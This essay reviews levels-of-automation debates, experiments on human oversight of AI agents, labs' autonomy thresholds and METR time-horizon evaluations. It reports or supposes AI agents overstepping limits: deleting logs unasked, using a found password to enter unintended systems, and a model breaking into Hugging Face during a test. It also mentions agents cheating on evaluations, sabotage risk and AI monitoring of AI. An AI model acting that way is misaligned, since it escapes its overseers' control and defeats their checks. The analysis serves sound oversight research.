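Critics' best practical evidence against ranking autonomy by level comes from airlines. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had defined strict levels of cockpit automation, then abandoned them after using them in training and operations. Pilots can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately. Even three such features allow eight combinations, and some are hard to rank. For example, neither flying with only the autopilot on nor flying with only the automatic throttle on is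 clearly a higher level than the other. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning's other example is weaker because it is only one industry group's opinion, whereas the airlines had tried levels in daily work. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone was finding levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. The speaker's technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings and decided they weren't suitable for designing drilling automation.

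Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defended levels as useful and said that researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that critics can reject a theory without supplying a replacement. They are right about prediction, since a designer who trusts a wrong forecast may do worse than one who has none. But levels also serve as descriptions. A company can state that releases are at level 5, meaning that a person must approve them, without predicting how well that person will check them.

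Endsley and Wickens both defended levels as part of a broader model. According to Kaber's summary, Endsley found levels useful but wanted a model that covered more design decisions, such as the interface. In the slides for *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley treats the level as one of several choices, along with which functions to automate and when. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that researchers could address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the degree of automation model and elaborating others.

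Sheridan, who co-invented the ten levels, was closer to the critics than to Kaber on prediction. He argued that it might be impossible to make a science of dividing functions between people and machines. In a passage quoted by EE World Online, he expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Kaber's position had also become more modest by 2019. He recommended using the original levels at the concept stage to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, then turning to several other methods, including some from his critics. Other researchers have since added to levels without discarding them. Van Tuijn et al., for instance, discuss team design patterns, diagrams that show how members of a human-machine team share tasks and responsibilities.

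### Where the scales fail for general-purpose agents

The human factors scales suit settings where the task is fixed and has separable stages, the operator can follow what the machine is doing, and the machine stays within its permissions. With general-purpose agents, all of these conditions can fail.

The ticket company's engineer sets the agent's goal by asking for a repair, but doesn't set its subgoals. The agent might decide that it needs a full copy of the customer database to reproduce the fault, and then that it should delete some old logs to free disk space for the copy. If the engineer has to approve the release, the release decision is at level 5. But the deletion is close to level 10, because the agent decided for itself that the logs needed deleting.

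Gao and colleagues would let advanced agents change operational goals but leave fundamental goals and critical decisions to people. This is sensible, but it is hard to tell in advance which decisions are critical. For example, deleting old logs can seem routine even though someone may later need them to work out which customers to repay.

A defender of levels could propose rating each subgoal separately, but this works only after the agent has finished and the engineer can read what it did, because nobody can list the subgoals in advance. Kaber writes that Neelam Naikar, another contributor to the 2018 issue, distinguished between who does what and who *can* do what. A rating based on the finished repair covers only what the agent did, while a company deciding whether to trust the agent needs to know what else it could have done.

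An agent's stages also overlap. To find out whether the site charges a card twice, the agent may have to charge a card, which both gathers information and acts on the world. A company that let the agent gather information freely but required approval for actions would have to decide whether the charge needed approval. Bradshaw and colleagues make the related objection that levels encourage people to see activity as a sequence when much of it happens at the same time.

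An agent's authority may also change halfway through a job. After approving 30 harmless commands, the engineer might switch to automatic approval. In Endsley's slides, the level for a task can shift as needs change, and the company could record each switch. But if the agent finds a password in a file it has permission to read, it can enter a system that nobody meant to open to it, without any change to its settings or recorded level.

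The assumption that a machine stays within its permissions fails if an agent uses a password it was not permitted to use. If a model finds a way to act without approval, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face during a test, a level 5 rating describes only what people intended. A level based on an agent's settings is therefore reliable only where the scaffold enforces those settings.

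Porter and colleagues warn that a low level can also make a system look safer than it is, because a single number hides features such as how loosely people have specified the system's task. They propose scoring eight characteristics from 0 to 5 instead. This distinguishes systems much better, but allows about 1.7 million combinations of scores (6⁸). Nobody could write a separate rule for each combination, so a regulator would have to sort them into groups, and might well end up ranking the groups.

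### Checking 600 actions an hour

The right to veto an action is only useful to someone who has time to understand it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one:

600 actions × 30 seconds = 18,000 seconds = 5 hours

An agent that takes 600 actions an hour would outpace a reviewer who can check only 120. At level 5, where the agent has to wait for approval, it would slow down to 120 actions an hour. At level 6, where it goes ahead unless someone objects in time, it would keep its speed, but nobody would check the other 480 actions, even though the reviewer could formally veto any of the 600.

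A reviewer who checks a fifth of the actions at random will often miss rare mistakes. If three of the 600 actions are harmful, the reviewer has about a 51 per cent chance of seeing none of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

The company could instead have software pick out the riskiest 5 per cent of actions for review. That would leave 30 actions an hour, which would take 15 minutes to check. But the software would then hold part of the authority, since any action it didn't flag would go ahead without a person seeing it.

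The company might also have a second AI model approve the first one's actions. The level then depends on what counts as "the computer". If only the first model counts, the arrangement is at level 5, because another party has to approve each action. If both models count, it is at level 7, because together they act without a person's permission. The second rating is the better measure of how much authority people have kept.

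A second model may still make the system safer, and OpenAI includes oversight by other AI systems among its possible safeguards. The benefit depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent makes ten harmful mistakes and the second model independently has a 90 per cent chance of catching each one. It would miss one on average. But if the second model is a copy of the first and can't recognise five of the ten, it would miss those five and an average of 0.5 of the others.

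### Objections to the labs' thresholds

Most of the labs' thresholds measure what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency, with little regard to who is supervising the system. For example, the ticket company's approvals did not affect whether most of the thresholds were met.

The thresholds also treat ability as a property of the model, although it depends partly on the scaffold. The Defense Science Board similarly complained that people defined autonomy in military robots as a component of the machine, when it was a capability of people and machines working together. Even if a lab tests a model with the best scaffold it has, a customer may later build a better one that gives the model a longer memory or divides a project among 50 copies. With that scaffold, the model might do something it couldn't do in the lab's tests. Labs can allow a margin for such improvements, but they have to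 guess how large it should be.

A weak model with wide permissions may cause harm without coming near a threshold. Suppose the ticket company lets a simple chatbot issue refunds without approval. If it handles 10,000 requests a day and wrongly refunds $40 on 2 per cent of them, the company loses $8,000 a day. A far stronger model that could only draft refunds for staff to approve couldn't make any of those payments by itself. Anthropic's high-stakes threshold depends partly on access, but it also requires some capacity for subterfuge and a plausible route to catastrophe, so a model that wiped a company's records by accident wouldn't qualify.

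The labs can reply that their thresholds are meant to trigger safeguards, not to describe deployments. A lab has to choose security measures before it knows how customers will use a model, and anyone who stole the model could remove every approval step. It makes sense for such thresholds to ignore human oversight, because nobody can guarantee that it will continue. The labs' frameworks also concern severe harm, so they can leave the ticket company to handle mistaken refunds.

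This reply is convincing for theft and for models that a lab hasn't yet released. It is weaker for the agents that labs use in their own research, because the lab chooses the scaffold, grants the permissions and employs the reviewers. The lab could record which decisions its staff still approve and how long they spend on each. Anthropic's high-stakes threshold and its reporting rule for fully autonomous research cover only part of this.

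## Experiments on levels of automation and human performance

Critics and defenders of levels of automation disagree about whether a machine's level predicts how well people will work with it. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, often by giving people the same task at several levels and then making the automation fail.

### Why automation might leave people unprepared

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers automate most of a job and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over in an emergency. Bainbridge argued that constant watching is exhausting and that operators who no longer do the job get out of practice. They may therefore need more training than manual operators to be ready for rare but crucial interventions. She also noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people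 who had once run them by hand, skills that later generations of operators wouldn't have.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who control a process by hand build up this knowledge gradually from their own predictions and decisions, so someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have it.

The out-of-the-loop problem therefore has two parts, lost awareness and lost skill. A laboratory session can detect the loss of awareness, which can happen within minutes, but it reveals little about the loss of skill, which takes months or years.

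### Three early experiments

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions, and then made the system fail. People who had worked with more automation were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to decide for themselves. Intermediate levels of automation preserved awareness and people's ability to recover from the failure better than full automation did.

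Endsley and Kaber's test of their own ten-level taxonomy complicated this picture. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a simulated control task at various levels, and the automation failed several times. The effects depended on which function the computer took over:

- Implementing: people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. If they had played no part in carrying out the actions, they recovered worse from a failure.
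- Generating: a person and a computer that generated options together did significantly worse than either did alone.
- Selecting: when the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly.

The result for generating options fits poorly with the taxonomy, because Endsley and Kaber designed the intermediate levels to keep operators involved, and at levels 4, 5 and 6 the person and the computer both generate options. People became more aware after giving up the decision of which option to select, which fits poorly with Bainbridge's argument. They may simply have had more time to look at the displays.

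Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) used a simulated telerobot (a robot that a person controls from a distance) and got results closer to Bainbridge's prediction. With more automation, operators had a lower workload and performed slightly better in normal operation, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to take over.

### Combining 18 experiments

Experiments like these were small and disagreed with one another. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They were testing what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. On this view, more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails.

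The experiments used different tasks and scales, so the researchers compared them by degree of automation, which rises with a higher level or a later stage. This measure can't rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by each outcome, and treated results that didn't differ significantly as tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings match. Without ties, the formula is:

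τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, which makes three pairs to compare. If performance improves with automation in two pairs and worsens in one, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A tau of 1 means the outcome always rises with automation, and −1 means it always falls.

The table gives the average tau for each outcome, with the values for the three early experiments where the meta-analysis included them.

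| Outcome | Endsley and Kiris | Endsley and Kaber | Kaber, Onal and Endsley | Average | Experiments in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | – | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.84 | 0.03 | −0.41 | −0.34 | 9 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | – | – | – | 0.29 | 8 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 0 | 0.80 | −0.78 | −0.24 | 12 |
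| Situation awareness | −0.84 | 0.60 | −0.63 | −0.29 | 11 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but only the benefit in normal operation is strong. The results for awareness and workload were barely significant or just short of significance, and individual experiments found opposite effects. The value of 0.80 for workload in Endsley and Kaber's experiment is hard to reconcile with their report that workload was lower when the computer selected the options. Ranking all the conditions on a single scale can hide an effect that comes from one function.

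Tau also measures only the consistency of an effect, not its size. If an experiment compares two conditions and finds a significant difference, its tau is 1 or −1, whether people took two seconds or two minutes longer to recover.

### The step from analysing to choosing

The meta-analysis is best known for its claim that the drawbacks of automation increase when a system moves from analysing information to choosing an action. For example, a hospital system is analysing information when it alerts staff to a patient's symptoms and suggests a diagnosis, and choosing an action when it recommends a treatment. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, compared with 0.51 and −0.34 overall.

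Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay more aware when they choose actions themselves than when they watch a machine choose. They found no middle level of automation without drawbacks, since every increase seemed to make recovery somewhat harder. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failed recovery would be serious.

The evidence for a sharp boundary is thin, however. The researchers looked for it only after they had the overall results, and only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Those two, with taus of −0.82 and −1, make the boundary a reasonable hypothesis but are too few to establish it.

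Even if the boundary is real, it doesn't help the theatre ticket company choose between its three setups. The agent proposes every command in all three, so they are all past the boundary, including the one where the engineer approves each command.

### Licensed operators in nuclear control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students, and another tested air force staff who were new to the task. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) revisited four studies in nuclear control room simulators for evidence from more realistic work.

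In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half of full reactor power. Operators had to help when something failed, and they weren't used to automation that controlled the whole plant, so they should have been prone to losing track of what was happening. The researchers screened the data for signs of this and found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators were in the loop. After process experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

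In a 1998 study, experts sorted six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm this classification from records of how often and how long the plant's automatic devices ran, and how often operators had to take over from them. Different formulas gave such different answers that almost any classification was possible, which raised doubts about the levels themselves. The original researchers had also deliberately let the scenarios differ in other ways to keep them realistic, which made the effects of automation hard to isolate.

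The other two studies were controlled experiments on software that helps operators follow written procedures. The first took place in a simulator at the French electricity company EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. However, most participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone instead of in crews, and they could ignore the software.

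The second experiment was a better test because it used licensed crews, who carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures.

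### Was it a fair test?

Three of the meta-analysis's four authors replied, together with Angelina Sebok. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues' main objection is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant wouldn't close, but the procedure software kept working. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice.

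They also criticise the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show how performance differed between normal operation and failures. With eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real effect on how crews handled failures.

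When asked directly, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because they saw no matching decline in performance. Wickens and colleagues think the reports deserved more weight because these questions were the closest to the theory.

Because of these objections, the experiment can't refute the lumberjack effect. But the objections aren't evidence that the effect occurs among professionals. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts: airline pilots, air traffic controllers and military staff controlling unmanned aircraft. Of those, only the air traffic control experiment seems to have measured recovery from a breakdown, and it found no effect of automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work.

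By 2024 the dispute had moved on to what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson studied several airline accidents and drew up a taxonomy of failures for designing experiments.

### Robots, trains and cars

Other experiments support parts of the theory. Li, Wickens and colleagues varied the stage of automation in a simulated robotic arm and tested people in routine and abnormal situations. The meta-analysis included an early version of this work, which showed the clearest pattern of any experiment in it. More automation was correlated with better routine performance, lower workload and poorer awareness, each with a tau of 1 or −1.

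Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, compared levels of automation in railway signalling. Workload fell as the level rose, in both normal and disrupted running. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level. A middle level gave much of the benefit, possibly at a lower cost. This is good evidence that automation can help when the work becomes difficult. However, because the disruption affected the train service rather than the automation, the experiment doesn't show how signallers would cope if the automation failed.

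Driving experiments suggest that people's awareness depends on what they do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) combined studies of cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with studies of systems that do most of the driving. With both, drivers who did other tasks were less aware of the situation than manual drivers. The review treats highly automated driving differently from cruise control because the driver can turn to something else. With cruise control, the driver still has to watch the road.

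More recent studies of partial automation have had mixed results. According to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), some found that it left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Letting people edit the plan or approve the steps

Experiments with AI agents are newer, and few vary the agent's authority. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) varied it in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 347 people online and analysed results from 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks or produced unusually poor plans. Participants worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those now in use. The agent first wrote a plan for an everyday task, then carried it out in a simulation, one action at a time.

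The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions, in which they could edit the plan, check each action before the agent took it, do both, or do neither. Checking each action is close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the agent chose an action and waited for the participant to approve it, give feedback or specify a different one. When participants couldn't check actions, the agent took them without waiting, as at level 7.

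Each person did six tasks. The table gives the share of attempts with a correct result, overall and for three of the tasks.

| Task | No involvement | Checked actions only | Edited plan only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Changing an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (correct plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

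Overall, involving people made no significant difference, but it helped in some tasks and hurt in others. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. People who could edit the plan sometimes fixed this, while people who could only check actions never did. In the Japan task, the plan was fine but the agent made a mistake later, so checking actions helped and editing the plan didn't. In the alarm task, where the agent nearly always succeeded by itself, people who edited the plan made the results worse.

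In this experiment, the best stage at which to involve a person depended on where the agent was going to go wrong. Nobody knows that beforehand, so it is hard to choose a single level of automation that will suit an agent. If the same pattern holds for today's models, which write good plans more often, people who edit plans will do harm more often than they did in the experiment.

Involvement didn't make people better judges of the agent either. The agent's plan for one task, booking a television repair, was flawed. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 90 per cent of those with no involvement trusted it, as did 97 per cent of those who would later check each action. Taking part also made the work more demanding. He and colleagues found that editing plans raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while checking actions affected how much effort people felt they were making.

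### How often to ask

A company that wants people to check an agent's work also has to decide how often they should check it. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and has a 3 per cent chance of making a mistake at each one. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is only about 40 per cent (0.97³⁰). If the user checks only at the end, an early mistake could mean redoing all 30 steps. Checking after every ten steps means redoing at most ten, but it interrupts the user two more times.

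Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. They first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. Participants typically checked the result, looked through the history from the beginning to find the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. The model estimates how long each of these activities takes and places the checks where they minimise the expected total time.

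In a test with 48 people, these intermediate checks reduced completion times by 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The test didn't include approving every step, although one person in the earlier study said they would rather do the job themselves than check each one. It also measured time more than vigilance, and the checks save time only if people notice the agent's mistakes when it stops to ask.

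### Whether people notice mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and asks for approval before irreversible actions. In the first study, people and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One participant asked for a pizza with extra items. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

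The researchers then redesigned the information the agent gave people. Their final version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 people, but they give reason not to assume that better explanations make supervision more reliable. People often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

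*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about programming agents. Thirty-six people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent edited the code without asking and the person decided when to hand it over, which resembled the ticket company's release-only setup. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault, meaning it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

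People readily dealt with the visible faults but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People who caught faults also spent a larger share of the time not typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking.

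More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no difference. This fits Bainbridge's concern, because programming skill helped people supervise, and they would practise it less if an agent did the programming. The result doesn't show that using agents erodes the skill, which would take a much longer study to test.

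A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In these experiments, people had full authority to reject the agent's work but often didn't use that authority. A level 5 rating would be accurate for the coding tasks, yet most of the silent faults would still have reached customers. Dissanayake and colleagues varied the faults but not the level of automation, so their results don't show whether people would have caught more faults if they had approved every edit.

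Supervision can still be worthwhile. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how agents that operate websites by clicking and typing respond to dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as hidden terms or defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised an agent, but they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

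### What laboratory tasks can show about agents

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer, so they can count the mistakes that people miss. A company can't easily count them from its own records, because a fault that nobody notices may never be recorded. Random assignment also lets researchers conclude that a change in the agent's authority caused a change in the results. He and colleagues could use random assignment, whereas a company that compared its most supervised agents with its least supervised ones would probably be comparing different jobs as well.

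The older experiments mostly tested a different kind of failure, though. In the meta-analysis, "failure" meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. An agent more often fails by handing over plausible work that is wrong, and a person who doesn't notice the error won't take over. The ticket company therefore can't use the tau of −0.34 for recovery after a breakdown to estimate how likely its engineer is to spot a bad fix.

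Laboratory agents also fail far more often than a useful product would. Four of the six programming tasks began with faulty code. If an agent made a serious mistake once in 500 jobs, its supervisor would see hundreds of good results in a row, and might check less carefully than people who had just seen the agent fail. In everyday work, people may therefore fix a smaller share of silent faults than the 39 per cent they fixed in the experiment. But an engineer who knows the company's software and will have to answer for a mistake may check more carefully than a volunteer.

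General-purpose agents are much easier to classify when their goal is fixed, as it was in these experiments. Participants received a list of requirements or a question with a correct answer, and judged whether the agent had met the requirements or answered correctly. They didn't have to decide whether the agent should have copied a customer database or deleted old logs along the way. The experiments provide little evidence about whether people would notice an agent pursuing an unapproved subgoal or using a password it wasn't supposed to have.

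Few researchers have varied an agent's authority while keeping everything else the same. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) did so with an agent that wrote messages for people. Depending on the condition, the agent needed approval for every message, only for those that might contain sensitive information, or for none. The experiment measured people's trust and privacy concerns, not whether they caught mistakes.

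To test the lumberjack effect properly, researchers would have to give people the same agent at several levels of authority for weeks, let it make rare, realistic mistakes, and then take it away. They could then measure separately how many mistakes people caught and how well they did the job without the agent. None of these agent experiments measured how people performed once the agent was gone.

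## Tests of whether a model has crossed an autonomy threshold

When AI labs test whether a model has crossed an autonomy threshold, they normally give it a task and score what it produces, with nobody approving its commands or answering its questions. Experiments on supervision, by contrast, study a person and an agent together. The labs' scores are evidence of the model's capability, but they don't measure how well it would work with a supervisor.

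### From test to verdict

A typical assessment has six steps:

1. Task suite: evaluators collect tasks that resemble the work described in the threshold, such as making a training program run faster.
2. Elicitation: they try to get the model to show its full ability, mainly by giving it a good scaffold, clear instructions and enough time.
3. Score: they count the tasks the model completes, or compare its results with those of skilled people.
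4. Alert level: they check the score against a level somewhat below the threshold, which leaves time to prepare safeguards.
5. Expert judgement: researchers weigh the score alongside other evidence, such as staff surveys and the lab's rate of progress.
6. Decision: the company's leaders decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models and describes its elicitation and scoring in detail in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

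Weak elicitation can make a model look far less able than it is. If a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, a scaffold that made ten independent attempts and could recognise a correct answer would solve it 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. It thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and began tracking these gaps.

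Setting the alert level requires a forecast of how much better the next model will be. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin wide enough to cover a sixfold scale-up. The company later reported that it couldn't confidently predict such a margin with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure of how much a model can do alone is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do them.

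METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For two people who took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

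METR then records how often the agent succeeds at each task and fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b is the slope. The base-2 logarithms count doublings, so the step from one hour to two matters as much as the step from four to eight. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. With a larger b, the chance of success falls more sharply as tasks get longer.

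Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. These lengths are four doublings apart, and because the curve is symmetrical, the 50 per cent point is halfway between them. Two doublings from half an hour gives a horizon of two hours. To find the slope, put the half-hour result into the formula:

0.8 = 1 / (1 + exp(−2b)), so exp(−2b) = 0.25 and b ≈ 0.69

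The curve then gives a prediction for any other length of task.

| Time a skilled person needs | Agent's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 11% |

With real data, METR uses results from many tasks and looks for the curve that fits them best.

A company would rarely accept an agent that fails half the time. On the same curve, the agent reaches 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person a little over a minute. METR also publishes horizons for 80 per cent success, but not for 99 per cent. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

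A model with a 50 per cent success rate across a set of tasks can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest horizons and their error ranges

In its original paper, METR estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are much higher but much less certain. *The Autonomous Frontier* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

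To narrow these ranges, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the models were improving faster than the suite. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* puts its horizon at about 12 hours, though the author didn't take that number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and people have often guessed how long those take.

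In March 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the intervals around its time horizon estimates often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so a model estimated at 12 hours could have a horizon anywhere from 6 to 24 hours. None of the tasks took a person more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite can show that a model above that level is very capable, but it can't distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

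### What a time horizon leaves out

The hours in METR's time horizon are the time a person would need for a task, and METR warns against reading them as how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might need approval every minute, or it might run for weeks on easy work.

METR also warns against assuming that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can do a professional's daily work. Its timings come from people who are new to the task, like a freelance contractor on the first day. An engineer who knows the project may be much faster. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically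 valuable work.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can score. To see how much this matters, METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete each one. METR scored the agents' work with automatic tests and had people review it against a set of criteria. Agents did substantially worse under human review, so counting code that passes the tests probably overstates how much work an agent can finish.

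A long horizon is therefore relevant to the labs' research thresholds but isn't enough to show that a model has crossed one. A model that can complete week-long programming projects might still choose poor research questions, and then it couldn't replace a lab's research staff.

### Anthropic's verdicts and an outside check

Anthropic's early autonomy tests used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. As models became able to do these tasks, the company had to rely more on judgement. In February 2026 it admitted that its verdict on Opus 4.6 was more subjective than it would like, and it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. It had already committed to writing such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to an uncertain test, because the precaution no longer depended on the verdict.

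Anthropic also measures how much of its own research Claude does. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The measure gives more weight to tasks that would take people longer. It relies partly on Claude's ratings, which could introduce errors that human raters wouldn't make.

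The threshold for acceleration, however, depends on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In a public document in August, Anthropic concluded that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible.

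METR had access to the private version's figures, and from them it worked out a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

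METR also made its own estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

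| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
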